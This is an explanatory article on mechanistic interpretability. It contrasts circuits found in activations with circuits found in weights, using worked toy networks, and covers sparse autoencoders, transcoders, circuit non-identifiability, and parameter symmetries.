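# Neural network circuits in weights and in activations: how the two descriptions relate

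## What it means to find a circuit in activations or in weights

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers automatically, so the people who build a network do not know in advance how it will arrive at its outputs. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to work this out after training by examining the network's internal computation as well as its outputs.

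Much of the field's work consists of looking for circuits. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out one identifiable computation, such as detecting a curve in an image or recalling which continent a city is on. "Part" can mean either a pattern in the network's activations, which are the values it computes afresh on each input, or a portion of its weights, which are the fixed numbers it uses to compute them. A researcher who has found a part in the activations has not automatically found one in the weights.

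### A network small enough to compute by hand

The units of a network are neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer.

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, a hidden layer of two neurons, and one output y:

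h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂),  y = h₁ + 3h₂

The network has six weights, four in the first layer (2, −1, −1, 1) and two in the second (1, 3). Most networks also add a constant, called a bias, to each sum, but here the biases are zero. The weights and biases together are the network's parameters.

| | Input A = (1, 0) | Input B = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum at neuron 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Sum at neuron 2 | −1 | 1 |
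| Activations (h₁, h₂) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Output y | 2 | 3 |
| Weights | 2, −1, −1, 1, 1, 3 | 2, −1, −1, 1, 1, 3 |

The columns have different activations but the same weights. The activation space of the hidden layer is a plane, where input A gives the point (2, 0) and input B gives (0, 1). Parameter space has six dimensions, and the whole network is the same point in it, (2, −1, −1, 1, 1, 3), for every input.

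Only training moves that point. A loss function scores how far the output lies from the desired one, and the gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Gradient descent shifts each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose the desired output on B is 5 and the loss is the squared error, (3 − 5)² = 4. The gradient is then −4 for the output weight of neuron 2 and −12 for the weight from x₂ into neuron 2. For the other four weights it is zero, because neuron 1 is off and x₁ is 0. A step of size 0.01 raises the two weights from 3 to 3.04 and from 1 to 1.12, and the output on B rises from 3 to about 3.4. (The examples below keep the original six weights.)

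Large models follow the same pattern with many more neurons and weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, writes a standard block of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, as W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. This is the toy network with biases put back and the weights gathered into matrices W₁ and W₂. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that is small by current standards. Each of its blocks has 3,072 hidden neurons, so a point in the activation space of those neurons has 3,072 coordinates, compared with about 67 million for the point in parameter space.

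### Circuits in activations

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, and researchers often model it as a direction in activation space. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that set out the circuits research programme, describes a direction as a linear combination of the neurons in a layer. In the toy network, the direction (1, 0) corresponds to neuron 1 alone, while (1, 1) corresponds to h₁ + h₂, which neither hidden neuron represents by itself. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that strengthening or suppressing a feature should shift the associated behaviour.

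Researchers began using directions because single neurons are often poor units of analysis. Olah and colleagues describe one neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They attribute such neurons to superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions by using directions that are not orthogonal. For example, a plane can hold only two orthogonal directions, but it can represent three features with directions 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is present, at strength 1, a readout along either of the other directions gives −0.5 instead of 0, and a ReLU removes this error by setting negative values to 0. If two features are present at strength 1, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, so the arrangement works well only when the features seldom occur together. Barez and colleagues still class superposition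 in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because neurons with several meanings can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature.

Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a set of features and the weighted edges between them in the original network. One of their examples links an early curve detector to a more sophisticated one through a 5×5 grid of weights, where the strong positive weights follow the shape of the curve. The definition included weights from the start, but the researcher chooses the nodes by looking at activations, then uses the weights only to connect them. In later work, the nodes may also be whole components of the network, and an edge may represent any flow of information between them. A circuit in activations is therefore a set of activation directions and the causal links between them.

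Researchers check such a circuit by ablation, which means removing a part of a network, or setting it to a neutral value such as zero, to see what depends on it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes the usual criterion, which is that the behaviour should stay intact when the experimenter ablates every connection outside the circuit. Neuron 1 meets this criterion on input A, because the output is still 2 with neuron 2 switched off. This shows that the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, but not that it is separate from anything else, because the same neurons and connections might also serve other behaviours that nobody tested.

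### Circuits in weights

The other approach starts from the point in parameter space and tries to split it. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, argue that gradient descent writes a network's mechanisms into its parameter vector, and that this makes the space of such vectors the natural place to look for them. A circuit in weights is then itself a vector in parameter space, one of several that add up to the network. For the toy network a split is easy to find:

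(2, −1, −1, 1, 1, 3) = (2, −1, 0, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 0, −1, 1, 0, 3)

The vector (2, −1, 0, 0, 1, 0) holds all the weights of neuron 1, and (0, 0, −1, 1, 0, 3) holds all those of neuron 2. Subtracting the neuron 2 vector from the network leaves the output on A at 2 but lowers the output on B from 3 to 0. When a computation takes more than one vector to describe, the circuit can be a subspace, which contains all linear combinations of several vectors.

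Braun and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store it may be spread across many neurons in several layers, but a vector in parameter space can cover them all because it has an entry for every weight. They propose that a single such vector implements the fact. If so, varying the weights along that vector would change the output on inputs where the model uses the fact, and deleting the vector should make no difference on all other inputs. This proposal about how networks are built is still a conjecture for large networks.

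In the toy network, the two kinds of circuit coincide because each neuron performs its own computation with its own weights. Zeroing the activation h₂ has the same effect on any given input as deleting the weights of neuron 2. However, an experimenter can zero an activation on one run and leave it alone on the next, while a deleted weight is missing for every input. When a computation is spread over many neurons, or one neuron takes part in several computations, it is no longer obvious which weights belong to a given activation direction, or whether any portion of the weights belongs to it alone.

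### Separability as a test

Two circuits are separable if one can be removed or altered without changing what the other does. An experiment to test this must specify what to alter, what must change as a result, and what must stay fixed.

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark that fixes all three for activations. Suppose a researcher claims that a feature in a language model encodes a city's continent separately from its language. The experimenter runs the model on a sentence about Tokyo and records the feature's value. The experimenter then runs the model on a prompt that asks for the continent of Paris, overwriting the feature with the value from Tokyo. The answer must change from Europe to Asia. When the experimenter does the same with a prompt about the language people speak in Paris, the answer must stay French. The score is the average of two success rates,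 one for answers that should change and one for answers that should stay the same.

Both halves are necessary. Overwriting the entire layer would probably change the continent, but it would also change the language. Overwriting nothing would preserve the language but leave the continent unchanged. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no feature that scores perfectly on both, because a model may not represent the two attributes separately, and they treat that as information about the model. This seems to be common, since according to *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026), the features that language models learn are often not isolated from one another.

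For weights, the thing to alter is a vector in parameter space. The experimenter subtracts it, or scales it down. The output must change on inputs that use the circuit, and must stay fixed on inputs that do not. The nearest thing to a formal statement comes from research on task arithmetic, a technique for combining fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a particular task, and the resulting change in the weights is a "task vector". *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) introduced a property called weight disentanglement, which Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, take up and try to explain. Write θ₀ for the original weights, τ₁ and τ₂ for two task vectors, D₁ and D₂ for the inputs that belong to each task, and f(x; θ) for the output on input x with weights θ. Disentanglement then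 requires that

f(x; θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂) = f(x; θ₀ + τ₁) for every x in D₁,

that the same hold with the tasks exchanged, and that the model behave as it did originally on inputs outside both sets. It must also hold when one scales either vector up or down.

This definition is limited in two ways when applied to circuits. First, it specifies only what must stay fixed, so a task vector made of zeros would satisfy it. A usable test of separability must also require that something changes. Second, it concerns vectors that researchers obtained by further training, one task at a time. For a circuit inside an already trained network, researchers don't have the vector in advance and must find it first.

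Bushnaq and colleagues use a stricter test for vectors inside a trained network. It must be possible to remove the parts that an input does not need in any combination, and by any fraction, without changing the output. Removing them all at once is not enough, because their effects can cancel. If one vector adds 2 to the output and another subtracts 2, a test that only deletes them together would count both as unneeded, even though deleting either one alone shifts the output by 2.

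Passing the test in activations does not guarantee passing it in weights. For example, continent and language may lie along separate directions in a late layer even though a single neuron in an earlier layer feeds both. Overwriting one direction then leaves the other unchanged, but deleting the weights that drive the shared neuron damages both.

### Separable on which inputs?

Whether two circuits count as disentangled depends on which inputs are in the sets D₁ and D₂, as the toy network shows. On inputs A and B, the weights of the two neurons look separable, because A needs only neuron 1, B needs only neuron 2, and deleting one neuron's weights doesn't change the output on the other's input. On a third input, C = (2, 3), both sums equal 1, so both neurons fire and the output is 1 + 3 = 4. Deleting neuron 2's weights lowers the output to 1, and deleting neuron 1's weights lowers it to 3.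 An experimenter who included C among neuron 1's inputs, on which deleting neuron 2's weights must not change the output, would report that the circuits are not separable.

Neuron 1 still contributes exactly 1 on input C, with or without neuron 2, so what it does has not changed. An experimenter must therefore also decide whether to hold fixed the final output or an intermediate contribution. In this network the contributions add up at the output, so each can still be seen separately. With more layers on top, they would pass through more nonlinear functions, and it would be harder to argue that what neuron 1 does is the same with or without neuron 2.

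Separability is always relative to particular inputs and interventions, in activations as well as in weights. In RAVEL, Huang and colleagues fit a method's features on some cities and prompts, then score the method on cities or prompts that were not used for fitting. They generally keep only cases that the model answers correctly without any intervention. A good score is therefore evidence of separability on inputs of that kind, and it leaves open what happens in, say, a long conversation about Paris. For weights, Bushnaq and colleagues advise asking which removals one would realistically want to perform, and on which data one cares about the result.

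### What depends on the difference

The distinction matters in practice because several goals of interpretability involve changing the weights or depend on them. Editing a model permanently means changing its weights, and an explanation in terms of activation directions does not by itself specify which weights to change or what else those weights do. Bushnaq and colleagues altered one small piece of one weight matrix by hand so that their model completed emoticons with a surprised face, though they chose the task because it looked promising.

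The same problem is more serious when removing an unwanted behaviour, because deleting too much damages other abilities and deleting too little leaves the behaviour in place. Barez and colleagues caution that even correctly locating a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour. The problem also affects prediction, because a model's weights and the input determine what it does on an unfamiliar input, whereas activations collected earlier cover only the inputs that someone ran.

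Most of the available tools nevertheless work on activations. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss and colleagues (2021) compared weights to the compiled instructions of a computer program and described them as what researchers fundamentally want to understand, but noted that researchers seldom looked at them beyond a network's first layer. Four years later, Braun and colleagues still described decomposing activations into sparse directions as the most popular approach. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that this approach may find features of the activations but miss the features that the model uses in its computations. Methods that work on weights include parameter decomposition, which learns a set of vectors that sum to the network's parameters, and the study of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters.

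## What activations alone leave undetermined

To look for circuits in activations, a researcher must first decide which directions in activation space count as features. Single neurons are a poor choice because of superposition, so researchers usually train an extra network to find candidate directions. A sparse autoencoder learns them from the activations of one layer, and a transcoder learns them from how a layer maps its input to its output.

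### Sparse autoencoders

Training starts with a large collection of activation vectors x, recorded at one layer while a language model processes text. The autoencoder turns each vector into a code z and then tries to rebuild the vector from the code:

z = ReLU(Ex + b),  x̂ = Dz + c

The matrices E and D and the biases b and c are the autoencoder's own parameters. The code is much longer than the vector, and each of its entries has a matching column in D, which is a direction in activation space. An entry of z gives the strength at which its direction is present. Training adjusts the parameters to minimise, on average over the collection,

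‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

*Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) explains that the squared term measures the reconstruction error and the sum penalises activity in the code. The constant λ sets the balance between them.

Suppose D has learned the three feature directions from the earlier example, each of length 1 and 120 degrees apart in a plane. The point (1, 0) is the first direction itself, so the code (1, 0, 0) rebuilds it exactly at a penalty of λ. The three directions add up to zero, so (2, 1, 1) also rebuilds it exactly, but at a penalty of 4λ. The penalty therefore favours the code with one active feature.

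Training a sparse autoencoder produces a dictionary of directions and, for each input, a short list of the active ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) cites theoretical and empirical results showing that this kind of training can recover the features that generated the data. Here the data are activations, and the loss does not measure what the rest of the network does with them. The reconstruction term ensures that the features in the code are also present in the activations, as *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes, but the network does not necessarily use them.

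The reconstruction is also imperfect, and a common score makes the error look small. Suppose a model's loss is 2 normally, 3 when the experimenter substitutes x̂ for x, and 13 when the experimenter zeroes the whole layer. The autoencoder has then "recovered" 10 of the 11 units of loss that zeroing adds, or 91%. But for a language model, a rise from 2 to 3 is a severe drop in ability.

### Transcoders

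A transcoder has the same two steps and the same penalty, but a different target. It receives the input to an MLP (multilayer perceptron, the two-matrix transformer block described earlier) and is trained to reproduce the block's output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes each feature as having an encoder vector, which determines how strongly the feature activates, and a decoder vector, which is scaled by that activation and added to the output. For the toy network in the previous section, a transcoder would be trained to output 2 for the input (1, 0) and 3 for the input (0, 1). Its training would not use the hidden activations (2, 0) and (0, 1), so it could compute the right outputs in a different way from the network.

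The transcoders in use are large. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses one per layer, each with 163,840 hidden units. It also describes cross-layer transcoders, which learn jointly to predict contributions to the outputs of all later MLPs.

Researchers use transcoder features as the nodes of a circuit and test them by intervention. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) describes changing a feature's value in the transcoder's code, which turns the code z into z′, and then adding D(z′ − z) to the MLP's real output while the model runs, where D is the decoder. Switching off a feature of strength 3 therefore subtracts three times its decoder vector and leaves the rest of the output unchanged, including whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.

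### Features of the activations and features of the model

In an Apollo Research essay on why activation space interpretability may be doomed, Chughtai and Bushnaq object to methods that break up one layer's activations without looking at the rest of the network. These include sparse autoencoders, single neurons and principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. They expect such methods to find features of the activations, which describe a layer's statistics compactly, rather than features of the model, which would make the whole network's causal graph as simple as possible. The essay gives four ways in which the two kinds of features can differ.

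Activations reflect patterns in the data whether or not the network uses them. Suppose every input lies on a circle, and the network only adds the two coordinates. A sparse autoencoder with a large dictionary will tend to give each short arc of the circle its own direction, because that describes the points sparsely and accurately. But the circle plays no part in the computation, since the network would add the coordinates of any other point in the same way. Chughtai and Bushnaq report that, in practice, the features an autoencoder finds depend heavily on the dataset used to train it.

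Critics reply that an experimenter can change a proposed feature and see whether the output responds. This test exposes features that have no effect, but it would not settle the case of the circle. Moving a point in almost any direction changes the sum of its coordinates, so nearly all the arc features would pass. Chughtai and Bushnaq accept that interventions give some evidence that a feature is causal, but doubt that interventions can distinguish a true feature of the model from a direction close to one. Ordinary transcoders have the same problem. If a layer only rotates the plane, a transcoder can learn arcs of the circle at the input and the corresponding rotated arcs at the output.

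Even where the network uses a pattern, the autoencoder may divide it up differently than the network does. In the essay's hypothetical example, activations lie along a curve in ten dimensions. An autoencoder might cover the curve with 500 features, each for a tiny segment, while the network uses 100 directions that divide most of the curve more coarsely but divide a few places that matter for its task much more finely. The activations alone don't show which places matter. Such curves do occur in practice. In GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, a curve in the earliest activations encodes each word's position in the text, and autoencoders trained on those activations find a set of features that follow it.

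Some critics see little harm in this, because a description can be useful at more than one level of detail, and knowing which concepts a model represents is already valuable. Bushnaq answers that one could defend single neurons in the same way, since they describe the activations without error and every feature of the model is some combination of them. The critics reply that people can read "red" and "square" but not a list of neuron values. That seems right if the goal is to learn what information a layer holds. It helps less with working out which computations are separate, because that depends on how the network divides up the information.

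The third problem is that an autoencoder can learn a single feature for a combination of features that the model represents separately. Suppose a layer represents red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles by adding a colour direction to a shape direction, all orthogonal and of length 1, and that later layers read colour and shape independently. The dictionary that matches the model is {red, blue, square, circle}, with two active features for each object and a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with one direction for each kind of object needs only one active feature, and its penalty is about 1.4λ because the sum of two orthogonal unit vectors has length √2. Training will therefore favour a "red square" feature over separate "red" and "square" features.

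Changing λ does not help, because the combined dictionary has a lower sparsity penalty at any value. With different data the preference can reverse. If three colours and three shapes are active at once, the combined dictionary needs nine active features and the factored one needs six. In both cases the statistics of the data determine which dictionary is preferred, and the network could be using either set of features. One critic points out that a researcher could notice from the activations alone that the four objects factor into colour and shape. The reply is that this is true but would not show that the model treats colour and shape separately. Another critic suggests adding up the downstream effects of "red square" and "red circle" to recover the effect of "red". This works, but it requires information about the later layers.

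The fourth problem is that computing a function leaves by-products in the activations. The essay's example is a layer of ten neurons that approximates x², but three neurons are enough to show it:

h₁ = ReLU(x),  h₂ = ReLU(x − 1),  h₃ = ReLU(x − 2),  y = h₁ + 2h₂ + 2h₃

For x = 1, 2 and 3 the hidden activations are (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1), and the outputs are 1, 4 and 9. The output depends only on the direction (1, 2, 2) in activation space. A network with output weights (1, 0, 0) would have exactly the same hidden activations but return any positive x unchanged, so no analysis of those activations could determine which of the two functions the network computes.

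In this case the output weights reveal the direction (1, 2, 2), as would the gradient of the output with respect to the hidden activations. Chughtai and Bushnaq argue that finding such directions becomes much harder when many computations overlap. They imagine a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 functions, each spread over ten neurons. Each function then occupies a ten-dimensional region of activation space in which perhaps one direction matters, and the regions overlap. An autoencoder would find directions that cluster around these regions and look related to particular tasks, but it would miss the ones that matter. A critic replies that such features would still be active on the right inputs, and that a transcoder could find x² further downstream. Bushnaq thinks this would probably work for x², though he expects an ordinary transcoder to struggle.

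The essay concedes that these arguments are not conclusive, which is why its title includes "may be". Its examples show that activations can fail to determine a model's features, but not how often this happens in a trained language model. The essay also suggests using weights to supplement or replace activations. One objection is that someone who knows every weight of a classifier that separates A from B still cannot tell whether it is safe without knowing what A and B are, which has to be learned from the inputs. This is a good reason to keep studying activations, but it does not justify studying them alone.

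### Features that do not fit one dictionary

Bushnaq makes a separate argument that would apply even to an ideal dictionary method. He points out that if each feature i has a single number cᵢ as its value, and projecting the activation vector a onto a direction fᵢ gives approximately that value, it does not follow that the features add up to the activations, a = Σcᵢfᵢ. Researchers often assume the first two claims and then tend to assume the third as well.

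His example is a language model that represents a thousand animals in a fifty-dimensional part of its activation space. The fifty dimensions stand for attributes such as size, furriness and length of tail, and each animal is a combination of them. Some circuits read the direction for "elephant" to look up facts about elephants. Others read the direction for "size", which the model also uses for houses and economies. The animal features and the attribute features each sum to the full activation a, so adding all 1,050 features together gives 2a.

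Halving every coefficient makes the sum correct but the individual values wrong. A circuit that reads "elephant" would then appear to get half its input from the elephant feature and half from fifty attributes. Using only one set is no better, because a graph of animals would have a thousand small connections to the size circuit, and a graph of attributes would have fifty for each elephant fact.

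One critic objects that the attributes are the real units here, because the model cannot represent an elephant without the attributes that define it. Bushnaq agrees that it cannot, but argues that the elephant direction is still special because particular circuits read it. A graph that leaves it out will make those circuits hard to recognise. The model can also represent a tiny elephant by adding the tiny and elephant directions, with an interference of about 1/√50, or 0.14, between them. He suggests looking for the circuits first, in the weights or in the step from one layer to the next, and then taking the directions they read and write as the features. The example is hypothetical, and he guesses, without measurements, that such cases are common in language models.

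### Many circuits that pass the same test

Causal tests of whole circuits might remove the difficulty of choosing features, since a wrong choice of parts should fail when an experimenter ablates everything else. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) checks this in networks small enough to try every possible circuit. The paper calls the issue identifiability, which in statistics means that the data and the assumptions allow only one answer.

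Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. They then tested every subset of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output by running it with the rest of the network removed. Of these circuits, 85 computed XOR perfectly.

For each of the 85 circuits, the researchers looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR, accepting a reading only if it was consistent with the neurons' activations on all the test inputs. They found 535.8 valid readings per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in total. They also started from an algorithm and searched for neurons that carry it out. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and these have different intermediate steps. To test a match,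 they replaced the value of an intermediate step in the algorithm with its value from another input, did the same to the corresponding neurons, and checked that the algorithm and the network still agreed. They tried two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search with logic gates other than XOR and with hidden layers of two to five neurons, and no network had exactly one circuit reading. The median number of readings rose from 38 in the smallest networks to 910,000 in the largest, even though they counted only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. The number fell when they trained a network on several gates at once, up to four, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause.

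Logic gates have only four distinct inputs apart from noise, so it is perhaps unsurprising that many circuits get them right. The same study found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. The search could not cover the earlier layers, so the figure applies to the whole network only if those layers also contain a valid circuit. It is unknown whether a language model tested on a rich set of inputs would have as many valid circuits.

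Méloux and colleagues also ask whether it matters that more than one explanation fits. If an explanation is meant to predict or control behaviour, several may serve equally well, much as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions. Any of the 85 circuits can be used to predict what the XOR network does on its four inputs. But the choice of circuit matters to someone who wants to delete XOR from a network without damaging its other abilities, because the circuits contain different weights and the test gives no reason to prefer one of them.

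### Unstable circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can run a circuit search repeatedly and compare the results. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this for GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters. The tasks were completing a sentence with the right person's name, making a verb agree with its subject, and continuing a span of years with a later year.

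The search scores each connection by how much the output changes when the experimenter replaces the value passing along it with the value from a corrupted input. It then averages the scores over a dataset and keeps the connections with the largest average scores. In GPT-2 small, where the researchers could compute the scores exactly, the standard deviation of a connection's score across inputs was typically about half the mean. With the faster approximation that most studies use, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

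These fluctuations also affect the circuits. The researchers drew 100 random resamples of each dataset, ran the search on each, and measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number in either. The average was 0.561, which means that two circuits of 100 connections would share about 72. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, with an overlap of 0.799. Some technical settings of the search had a much larger effect. On the task about years, two versions of the search gave one Llama model circuits of 10 and 28 connections that shared only three, though their error rates were 20% and 19%.

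The paper separates non-identifiability, which would remain with unlimited data, from instability, part of which may come from small samples and crude approximations. The instability should therefore not all be read as evidence for many equally good explanations. Many of the circuits were also poor. On the task about names, every circuit for that Llama model disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs, and differences among poor circuits are little evidence of how many good ones exist. The paper tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling exceeds 0.8.

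Circuits can also have different connections while doing the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models for the task of copying a word from earlier in a sequence. They varied only how common the words were in the training data. Circuits for rare and common words had different connections, which suggested that the models had specialised, but connections found only with one kind of word also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

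A negative result like this could mean that the tests are not sensitive enough, so the researchers also trained small transformers to follow two different rules and confirmed by direct ablation that the rules relied on different components. The same procedure detected two mechanisms in these models. It would still miss specialisation among features inside a component, the level at which sparse autoencoders and transcoders work.

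### What stricter tests can remove

Some of the ambiguity comes from lax testing. Makou and colleagues found that many studies select specific connections for a circuit but test it with every outgoing connection of its components left in. This inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Preferring the smallest circuit is a less promising fix than stricter testing. Méloux and colleagues found that this preference did not single out one explanation, and they doubt that researchers should reject an entirely different explanation because it uses one more neuron. They favour requiring researchers to justify what an explanation leaves out as well as what it includes.

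A series of experiments posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026 tests such requirements in a small XOR network. *How far can observation take us* starts with several subcircuits that all give the right answers and tries to distinguish them using only inputs and outputs. Subcircuits 34 and 44 remained tied both on noisy inputs and on inputs far outside the training range, such as (0, 10). In a second network, trained with almost no noise, subcircuit 44 did better on noisy inputs and subcircuit 47 did better on distant ones.

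Interventions helped a little in choosing between the candidate subcircuits. When the experimenters changed neurons that the subcircuit shares with the full network, keeping them within normal values, subcircuit 34 predicted the effect slightly better than subcircuit 44. When they pushed neurons outside the subcircuits to extreme values, every candidate stopped matching the full network, so the parts that each candidate left out could still affect the output.

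Testing those omitted parts directly separated the subcircuits most clearly. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* swaps values between a clean run and a corrupted one. Many subcircuits passed the usual tests, in which restoring the subcircuit's clean values brings back the right answer and corrupting them destroys it. The experimenters then tested whether restoring everything outside the subcircuit would bring the answer back while the subcircuit stayed corrupted, and whether corrupting everything outside would destroy the answer while the subcircuit stayed clean. If a subcircuit is a complete and independent explanation, neither should happen. Subcircuit 34 scored highest on both counts.

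That settled which neurons to include, but not which connections between them. Several versions of number 34 with different connections received identical scores, and the post suggests that methods based on activations may have reached their limit. The evidence for this is thin, since the scores come from only four inputs and a wider set might give the versions different scores. The tied versions differ in the weights they keep, so the post proposes to continue in parameter space. The weights record exactly which connections the network has, but they are ambiguous in another way, because different weights can compute the same function.

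## Different weights that compute the same function

In a fixed architecture, each setting of the parameters determines one function from inputs to outputs, but many settings can give the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) calls the set of all settings that give the same function the fiber of that function. A parameter symmetry changes the weights without changing the function, so it moves the network to another setting in the same fiber. Anyone looking for circuits in weights therefore has to work out which properties of the weights are part of the computation and which depend only on where in the fiber training happened to stop.

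### One neuron at three settings

The smallest example is a single ReLU neuron with input x, input weight w and output weight a, which computes a·ReLU(wx).

| (w, a) | Hidden activation at x = 1 | Output at x = 1 | Output at x = −1 | aw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 6) | 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| (2, 3) | 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| (6, 1) | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The three settings give the same output for every x because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. Multiplying w by c multiplies the activation by c, and dividing a by c cancels the change. The fiber therefore contains every point on the curve aw = 6 with w > 0. The curvature of the loss varies along this curve.

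The neurons (6, 1) and (1, 6) compute the same function, but someone who looked only at input weights would rank the first as six times as sensitive as the second, and someone who looked only at output weights would reverse the ranking.

### Exact symmetries of a hidden layer

The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping the two neurons of the toy network from the first section changes its parameters from (2, −1, −1, 1, 1, 3) to (−1, 1, 2, −1, 3, 1), but the output stays the same for every input. A layer of 3,072 neurons has 3,072! possible orders, a number with more than 9,000 digits.

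Each ReLU neuron also has a scaling symmetry, as in the table. Smooth nonlinear functions such as GELU, which is common in language models, do not have this symmetry exactly. Tanh, an S-shaped function that satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), has a sign-flip symmetry instead. Reversing the signs of a tanh neuron's input weights, bias and output weights leaves its contribution unchanged. A layer of n tanh neurons therefore has 2ⁿ·n! versions that differ only in order and signs. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026) uses the fact that a sign flip also preserves the overall size of the parameters, so a preference for small weights cannot determine the sign.

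A layer with more neurons than it needs has further symmetries. Neuron 2 of the toy network has output weight 3, so two neurons with the same input weights as neuron 2 can replace it if their output weights add up to 3, for example 1 and 2, or 10 and −7. A pair of neurons with identical input weights and output weights 5 and −5 adds nothing to the output, and neither does a single neuron with output weight 0.

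Neurons can also cancel without sharing input weights. For every z, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, so two ReLU neurons with opposite input weights can combine into a purely linear term. Three such pairs can add up to zero:

[ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁)] + [ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)] − [ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)] = x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ + x₂) = 0

All six neurons have nonzero output weights and respond to different inputs, but their combined contribution is zero. GELU satisfies the same identity, so this symmetry is not specific to ReLU.

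### Changes of basis inside attention

Besides MLPs, transformers contain attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. A head multiplies the activations at each position by three matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score, and the scores determine how the head mixes the values. A fourth matrix, the output matrix, converts the mixture into the head's output.

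Attention applies no nonlinear function to queries and keys before taking their dot product, so the query and key weights can change in many more ways than an MLP's weights can without changing the function they compute. Suppose a query is (q₁, q₂) and a key is (k₁, k₂), with score q₁k₁ + q₂k₂. Changing the weights so that the query becomes (q₁, q₁ + q₂) and the key becomes (k₁ − k₂, k₂) leaves every score unchanged. For example, the query (1, 2) and key (3, 1) become (1, 3) and (2, 1), and both pairs score 5.

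Zhao and colleagues replace an attention head's query matrix W_Q and key matrix W_K with W_Q·g⁻¹ and W_K·gᵀ, where g is any invertible matrix. The product W_Q·W_Kᵀ does not change, because g⁻¹ and g cancel. Similarly, replacing the value matrix W_V and output matrix W_O with W_V·g⁻¹ and g·W_O leaves the product W_V·W_O unchanged. If queries and keys have 64 coordinates, g has 4,096 entries, and it can be chosen separately for each head. A single coordinate of a query therefore has no meaning by itself in this formula, whereas a single ReLU neuron is determined up to scale.

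### Symmetries that hold only on the data

All the changes described so far preserve the output on every possible input. Zhao and colleagues distinguish them from changes that preserve the output only on a particular set of inputs, and from looser ones that preserve only an average over a data distribution.

Suppose the toy network only received inputs with x₁ = x₂. Neuron 1, which has input weights (2, −1), would then compute the same thing with weights (1, 0). But on input A = (1, 0), which such data would not include, its activation would fall from 2 to 1. This change of weights follows a degeneracy, a direction in parameter space along which behaviour on the data does not change. It is not a parameter symmetry, because the function changes on other inputs.

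It can be hard to tell from the architecture alone whether neurons are interchangeable. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) studies networks designed so that the neurons in a layer are not interchangeable, for instance by cutting different input connections for each one. If the inputs vary in only a few directions, a neuron without access to one pixel can often recover that pixel's value from correlated pixels. The neurons can then still exchange roles without changing what the network computes on the data, even though swapping them is no longer an exact symmetry.

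Someone interpreting a network can more safely ignore the difference between two weight settings if an exact symmetry connects them, because they will behave the same on every input. Two settings that agree only on the data can implement different computations, so their outputs may differ on unfamiliar inputs.

### When the function determines the weights

Sussmann proved in 1992 that if two minimal tanh networks with one hidden layer compute the same function, they differ at most in the order of their hidden neurons and the signs of those neurons' weights and biases. A network is minimal if no network with fewer hidden neurons computes the same function.

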